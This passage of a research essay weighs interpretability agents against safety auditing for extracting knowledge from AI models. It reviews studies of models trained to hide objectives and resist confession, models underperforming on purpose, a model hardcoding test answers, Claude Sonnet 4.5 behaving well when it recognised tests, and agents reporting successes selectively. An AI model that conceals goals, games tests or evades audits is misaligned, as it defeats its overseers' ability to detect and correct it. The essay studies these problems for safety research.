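Automation could make it practical to read and check so many steps. Language models already label features, and some now choose their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that explains the parts of a known circuit. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent receives 20 prompts like this and a list of the attention heads involved. For each head, it proposes three to five hypotheses, runs experiments to test them, and revises them. It needed about 14 tool calls per component, so running it is cheap compared with paying a researcher to do the same work.

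They compared the agent's explanations of six circuits, in models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-7B, with published human explanations. The agent's explanations often matched the human ones, though not consistently. But a simpler system, which read a fixed set of results once and couldn't run its own experiments, did about as well.

Agreement with published work was also a poor test. The agent showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published findings, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the findings were themselves doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues examined it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

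As a partial remedy, they propose a measure based on whether components are interchangeable. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference. This measure needs no human answer key, but it tests whether the components are alike rather than whether the description of their job is right.

Mechanist covers more of the research process. One agent forms hypotheses with the help of a database of about 13,000 studies on how AI models work, a second designs and runs experiments, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise. Wang and colleagues tested it on 16 recent papers. They gave it only the claim from each paper, and three human experts graded its attempt to test that claim:

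| What the experts graded | Mechanist's score |
|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiment | 83.3% |
| Execution | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

These scores are marks on a rubric, so 83.3% for design doesn't mean that one design in six was wrong. The general-purpose agent Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 percentage points lower. Mechanist averaged only 67.4% on safety papers, but the 16 papers covered nine topics, so that average probably comes from just one or two papers.

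The test also starts only from claims that published papers support. To make discoveries, an agent must reject false ideas, most of which will be its own. Adding claims that careful experiments had refuted would make it possible to measure the agent's false-positive rate, which matters more for microscope AI than a high score for method.

One of Mechanist's discoveries shows why somebody has to check the details. The system trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only the answers that appeared safe, and trained a "student" on them. The student then gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. According to the main text, both models started from Qwen3.5-9B, but according to the appendix, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The difference matters because both start from the same model in the standard version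 of this experiment. It may only be a mistake in the write-up, possibly made by a person, but readers can't tell which experiment took place.

### Trusting the AI that does the reading

Microscope AI is supposed to spare people from relying on a powerful model's answers. If an agent interprets the model for them, they rely on the agent's answers instead, which is an improvement only if the agent is easier to trust than the model.

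Existing tests provide little evidence about this, because the reader has been far more capable than the model it studied. Claude Opus 4.1 explained GPT-2 Small, and Mechanist used Claude Opus 4.7 to study models such as Pythia-1B. A microscope for a superhuman model would need either a weaker reader, which might not understand what it found, or one of similar ability, which might be as hard to trust as the model itself.

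An honest reader can also mislead people. Barez and colleagues warn that an automated system can repeat one systematic error across every feature it explains, whereas human researchers make somewhat independent mistakes. It may also report its successes selectively. If an agent tries 20 unrelated interventions on a part that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and reporting only that result would make it look like a discovery. People therefore need a complete log of the experiments, including the failures. Ordinary software can record this log without the agent's help.

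Another AI is a weak check on such a report. Language models' grades for the 16 reproductions differed less between the systems than the human experts' grades did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts were more sensitive to subtle errors in method. Although Mechanist can run on its own, they recommend using it alongside people, who set the goals and the criteria for success.

Barez and colleagues propose several safeguards. Human experts would review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones had already passed other tests. The system would explain each feature several times, with different language models, and send disagreements to a person. Auditors would plant features designed to fool it. The system would also state its confidence, and people would compare that with its results on cases where they know the answer.

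Reviewing a 5% sample of a dictionary with 34 million features means checking 1.7 million explanations. At a minute each, this would take one person about 14 years of full-time work. Estimating the overall error rate takes far less work. If 10% of the explanations are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between 8% and 12%, however large the dictionary is. But if only 100 of the features stand for concepts that nobody has, the sample will almost certainly contain none of them. Reviewers who care about new concepts have to sample those features separately, and they are least able to judge the explanations of those features.

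*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people decide what to review. As a proxy for reliability, the tool combines agreement between independently generated explanations with their scores. In a case study on 16,384 autoencoder features, the researchers used it to find failures and trace them to either the feature or its explanation. Agreement is a sensible way to find careless mistakes, but it is less useful when no explainer has the right word for the feature.

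People can depend less on the agent if they let it propose explanations but judge for themselves whether those explanations are right. They can switch off an attention head and measure what happens without trusting the agent, and they can test an extracted rule on new proteins without knowing how the agent found it. They depend on the agent most when they ask what it missed, because checking its proposals can't reveal an explanation it never proposed.

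### What a reliability claim should contain

"Our method is 90% reliable" could mean almost anything. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks that claims about a model's internals be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Barez and colleagues turn similar demands into five dimensions that researchers can measure:

| Dimension | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | How well each part's importance score matches the effect of changing that part |
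| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and wordings |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | How much better people predict the model with the explanation than without it |

Each dimension needs more than one number. For faithfulness, suppose a method gives three features importance scores of 1, 2 and 3, and removing each one changes the output by 10, 20 and 30 respectively. The correlation is perfect, but the scores are wrong by 18 on average. They could be used to rank the features, but not to predict how much an intervention will change the output.

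Mechanist's experiment on what James believes shows how the causal scores work. Switching off one attention head lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.34, and the necessity score is the share of performance lost:

necessity = 1 − 0.34/0.86 = 0.60

Accuracy on where the World Cup final really is fell only from 0.78 to 0.71. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested:

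specificity = 0.52/(0.52 + 0.07) = 0.88

The head therefore matters a lot for one task and much less for the other, although a longer list of other tasks might lower the second score. To score sufficiency, researchers would need a different experiment, replacing the activity of everything outside the head and measuring how much of the ability remains. On stability, Wang and colleagues found similar heads in a larger Pythia model and in OLMo, another model family. Researchers could test human interpretability by checking whether people who know about the head can predict the model's mistakes better than people who don't.

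Barez and colleagues acknowledge that measuring all five takes considerable resources, that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary, and that a method may do well on one kind of task and badly on another. A further problem for microscope AI is that all five dimensions concern the network, so a method could score perfectly even if the network had learned the metal marker instead of pneumonia. Completeness also refers to a behaviour someone has already chosen, and people who want to learn from a model don't know all the behaviours to ask about.

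A useful claim would therefore also give an error rate for whole chains of reasoning, measured on planted knowledge in models close in size to the one people want to read, and the number of tests behind that rate. High reliability takes many tests to establish. To be 95% confident that a method reads single steps with the 99.5% accuracy a 20-step chain would need, researchers would have to see it succeed on about 570 planted cases without a mistake.

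## Is extracting knowledge harder than auditing for safety?

Auditors, who inspect models for dangerous goals, behaviours or flaws, also need to interpret the largest models reliably. If extracting knowledge is no harder than auditing, better auditing tools should bring microscope AI closer. If it is much harder, those tools could become good enough for auditing but not for microscope AI.

The comparison depends on whether people want microscope AI in the weak sense, where one useful discovery is enough, or in the strong sense, where they have to make important decisions without the model.

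| | Safety audit | Extraction, weak sense | Extraction, strong sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people look for | Dangerous goals, behaviours or flaws | Any useful new knowledge | Everything that bears on a decision |
| Can they name it beforehand? | Often, but not always | Sometimes | Often not |
| How much must they cover? | The whole model, if they want to call it safe | One part | Every relevant part |
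| Might the model resist? | Yes, if it is deceptive | Probably not | Yes, if it is deceptive |
| How do they check a result? | Try to trigger the behaviour | Run an experiment | Run experiments, which can't reveal what they missed |
| Cost of a miss | A dangerous model in use | A lost discovery | A bad decision |
| Cost of a false finding | Delay and needless retraining | A failed experiment | A bad decision, if nobody tests it first |

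### Why extraction looks harder

Auditors usually start with a list of known dangers, such as deception or help with building weapons. They can write prompts that should trigger each one and train probes on labelled examples. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that he had come to favor probes, which he finds simple and boring but effective. But probes are little help with the most valuable kind of extraction, because nobody can label the examples.

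An auditor also needs less detail than someone extracting knowledge. Suppose a chemistry model has learned how to make an unknown poison. An auditor who finds evidence of this can restrict access to the model without learning the recipe. A chemist who wants to learn a new way to make a medicine needs the whole recipe, because nine steps out of ten may be useless to her.

The connections between concepts also matter less to the auditor. If a feature for deceiving people is active while a model reports its results, she has a reason to investigate, even if she doesn't know what activated the feature. Someone who wants to predict new cases without the model has to know what activates a feature and what it affects.

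### Why auditing looks harder

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Best-case transparency means understanding some part of a model, for example what one attention head does, and researchers can begin with whichever parts are easiest. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether it has a dangerous goal anywhere.

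Suppose a dictionary for a model has a million features, of which a hundred represent useful new concepts and one represents a dangerous goal that nobody thought to look for. Researchers who read 10,000 features at random have a 63% chance of finding at least one useful concept, but only a 1% chance of finding the goal. In the weak sense of microscope AI, one useful concept is a success, even if the other 990,000 features go unread. An auditor can't call the model safe until she has read nearly all the features, and even then the goal might lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

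In principle, finding a danger in a model is no harder than finding new knowledge in it, because one example is enough in either case. The hard part of auditing is showing that a model has no dangers, because that is a claim about every part of the model.

The model may also hide things. Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is playing along. Such a model could hide its deception by rarely thinking about it, or by behaving well until something very unusual happened, without needing to know how its thoughts appear in its activations. Hubinger compares this to people learning to trick a lie detector. By contrast, a protein model that only predicts has no obvious reason to hide what it has learned about folding.

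The tech tree has eight levels, which this table arranges by what the tools can do and how much they cover:

| | Best case | Worst case, if the model isn't deceptive | Worst case, even if it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the trained model | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Understand how training produced it | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Keep the tools accurate when training optimises against them | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Level 7 fills two cells because Hubinger suspects that the only way to understand a deceptive model may be to watch it develop during training.

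Extraction in the weak sense needs only part of level 1, where Hubinger saw no obstacle except scale. An auditor needs at least level 4 to rule out a danger. Even level 4 tools can't show her whether a model is deceptive, so she doesn't know whether to trust the result when she finds nothing.

The levels don't account for the fact that people may not recognise a new concept when they see it, which matters more for extraction than for auditing. Worst-case transparency covers properties that people would recognise on sight, even if they couldn't have described them beforehand. A jeweller in 1763 who came across separate features for jadeite and nephrite might have taken them for two copies of the same feature. She could have read every feature in the network, as an ideal auditor would, and still not learned that jade is two different minerals.

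### Auditing games

Researchers test auditors with games in which one team plants a problem in a model and others try to find it. The secret-keeping models described earlier are a simple version. In a more demanding game, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how people score its answers, and trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

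One tool from that game is user persona sampling, in which auditors make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal something it learned to hide only when speaking as the assistant. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what seems to be the same game and writes that several teams succeeded, some of which used interpretability tools productively.

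Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. More games would narrow this range, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer. In a separate game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could see only inputs and outputs failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

To run many more trials, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained the model either on conversations that show the behaviour or on documents that describe it, and then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. Every combination was used, which made 56 models.

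The agent, which uses Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and ends with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversation and user persona sampling | 53.2% |
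| Conversation and prefilling | 51.6% |
| Conversation and honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion means letting the model continue a text outside any conversation, and prefilling means writing the start of its reply. The figures for these two tools and for user persona sampling come from versions in which another language model writes a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the three tools did no better than conversation alone. Honesty steering changes the activations to make the model more honest, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions.

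Tools that read or change internals helped only with some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. For one version of a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with prefilling and 15 with text completion, so access to internals wasn't necessary even here.

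Sometimes a tool returned the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. This is discouraging for extraction, because cheating on tests is a familiar idea, and a reader who can't infer a familiar idea from a feature will presumably find it harder to infer a new one.

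A low success rate also makes a clean result weak evidence that a model is safe. On the hardest group in *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden problem, and that an audit catches 22.2% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A model that passed would still have an 8.3% chance of having a hidden problem. If the audit caught 90% of the problems, the chance would be 1.2%.

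The 5% is invented because *AuditBench* doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has something to find, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses. Like the secret-keeping models, its models got their behaviour from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them unusually easy to audit.

The way researchers plant a behaviour affects which tools can find it, so a tool can look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the behaviour itself. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examines 19 test models from an earlier collection with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into scores for words. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability, as measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

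### Behaviour that nobody planted

A secret planted in a model, such as the word "gold", is often easy to spot. An auditor can list the concepts active just before the model replies and look for any that didn't come up in the conversation. Something in the prompt usually causes natural behaviour, so this method doesn't work on it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested tools on odd behaviour they found in ordinary use.

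In one of the researchers' examples, the language model Gemma-3-27B explains a short program with a function that picks a random whole number. The function has two parameters, called "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

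Karvonen and colleagues collected over a thousand such cases for each of two models, where they knew from experiments whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and the proposed edit, and predicted the result. It could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and the same was true when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus.

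The tools almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. In the example, such a description would mention the parameter names and the wrong range without connecting them. An auditor might still find it useful as a hint, but the missing link is a large part of what people want to learn from extraction.

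The study didn't allow the agent to change the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Its results therefore aren't evidence against interventions such as the swap from Texas to California, or against methods that read the weights.

People often recommend interpretability tools as a source of hypotheses, even if the tools can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the cases appeared. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. So these four cases are weak evidence that the tool finds explanations nobody would have thought of.

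Reading a model's internals helped in at least one real audit. According to Nanda's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations that represents being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

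Steering can produce false findings too, as it did in *AuditBench*, so the true rate may not be 8%. But the result still showed that the original score of zero was misleading. The auditors needed one direction for a concept they could name and didn't have to know how the model recognised a test. Nanda (2025) points out in a talk about the case, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that this simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

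### How reliable auditing could become

Amodei's essay sets Anthropic the goal of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compares the long-term aim to a brain scan that would probably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching that aim within five to ten years, but he worries that very powerful AI may arrive sooner. Detecting most problems is a lower standard than worst-case transparency, which also has to rule out the remaining ones. A scan could meet the 2027 goal without teaching anyone what the model knows about the world.

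Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that no current approach, including interpretability, will make it possible to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems with high reliability. He used to think that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. Superposition and the errors in current tools already prevent confident conclusions, even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything. To prove that a model contains no deception, researchers would also have to know that they hadn't missed it. He would still use interpretability as one safeguard among several, since its mistakes may differ from those of behavioural tests.

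Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable". To be 95% confident that an audit catches 99.9% of planted problems, researchers would have to see it succeed about 3,000 times in a row, but *AuditBench* has only 56 models. Nanda leaves open the possibility that large numbers of AI researchers will find something better, which he doesn't feel able to predict.

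Later in 2025, Nanda announced that his team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They were disappointed with their progress, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, long chains of reasoning and models that act as agents. They now choose a goal that matters for safety and a task that measures progress towards it, then try the simplest methods first. One such task is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

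This is a change of method for auditing, because partial understanding can still catch problems. It is worse news for the strong sense of microscope AI, because a leading team has concluded that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. The team doesn't rule out the more ambitious work succeeding with time and investment. A commenter on the announcement objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have planned theirs around a practical goal.

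AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and recommends spending less on the whole approach. It compares networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough to hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. The article argues that if so short an explanation were adequate, developers could presumably have built a far smaller model. It adds that risks often arise in the rare cases such an explanation might leave out.

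The argument about size is weaker against microscope AI than against a one-paragraph explanation, because people could look up the parts they need, as programmers do with the Linux kernel. The argument about rare cases seems stronger against auditing than against extraction in the weak sense, because a rule that works for 95% of proteins would be a valuable discovery, but an explanation that covered 95% of a model's behaviour might miss the one situation in which the model is dangerous.

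The AI Frontiers article also criticises the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla uses for one task, and a slight change in the task's format made their explanation less accurate. The article recommends studying patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual circuits. The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a method of this kind. Its success supports the recommendation but counts against the article's claim that interpretability's returns have been roughly nonexistent.

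### When a network exceeds anyone's understanding

A more general objection is that people will never understand everything a useful network does, and the part they don't understand may matter.

For auditing, formal verification offers a possible reply. This means having a computer prove that a network has some property for every possible input. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and computes

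y = 2 × ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)

Each ReLU returns a number between 0 and 1. The first term is therefore at most 2, and subtracting the second can't increase it, so y never exceeds 2. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require knowing what the network is for. For a large network, the proof could be far too long to read, but people could rely on a small proof-checking program if they had verified that program themselves.

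Nobody has shown that it is feasible to prove that a frontier model has the properties auditors care about. Auditors would also need to state each property precisely, and nobody has a definition of deception as exact as "the output never exceeds 2." Even complete success would help little with extracting knowledge, because a proof would show that the network has the property without showing what it has learned.

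With extraction, people can instead discard whatever they can't understand and act only on the rest. The network can then be any size, since what it has learned affects the world only through human understanding. But people lose whatever they discard. That loss may be acceptable for knowledge of how the world works, where a few laws can cover many cases. It is likely to be much greater for skills. The rules of Go fit on a page, but even people who have studied the best programs play far worse than those programs do.

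### Why the strong sense needs an audit as well

Extraction in the weak sense is easier than auditing. Researchers could teach grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts without finding out what else the network contained. Extraction in the strong sense is harder than auditing, because people need to cover everything relevant to the decision, as an auditor would, and also understand it well enough to use it.

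Developers of microscope AI also need a safety audit. To meet Hubinger's condition that tools detect optimisation in time, developers have to show that no part of the predictor is optimising, which is a worst-case claim.

This audit would be narrower than a chatbot's. Flattering users and encouraging them to become attached, two of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, do no harm in a model that nobody talks to. The developers would look only for optimisation, on the theory that a model has to optimise before it can deceive. The tech tree calls this precursor checking. It could be easier than detecting deception, because the model would not yet be hiding anything. But it fails if a model can become deceptive without optimising first.

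Training a new model after a failed check makes the audit less trustworthy. Suppose that 90% of training runs produce a model that optimises, and that the check misses 10% of these but never rejects a harmless model. Out of 100 runs, nine optimising models and ten harmless ones would pass. Developers who kept training until a model passed would therefore have a 47% chance of ending up with one that optimises.

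Auditors of a model that predicts protein structures would also have fewer tools than auditors of a chatbot. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* work by making a model write revealing text, which a protein model can't do. Its auditors would depend on tools that read the model's internals, which were less successful.

Extraction that is complete enough could replace part of the audit. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one commenter suggests that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part, so any deception in the remaining 0.1% would have no effect. Another replies that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the small parts of models that they try to explain. In a further reply, a commenter warns that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, so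 people might run something they only thought they understood. Microscope AI would reduce this risk if it produced a law or procedure that people could apply themselves without running any part of the network.
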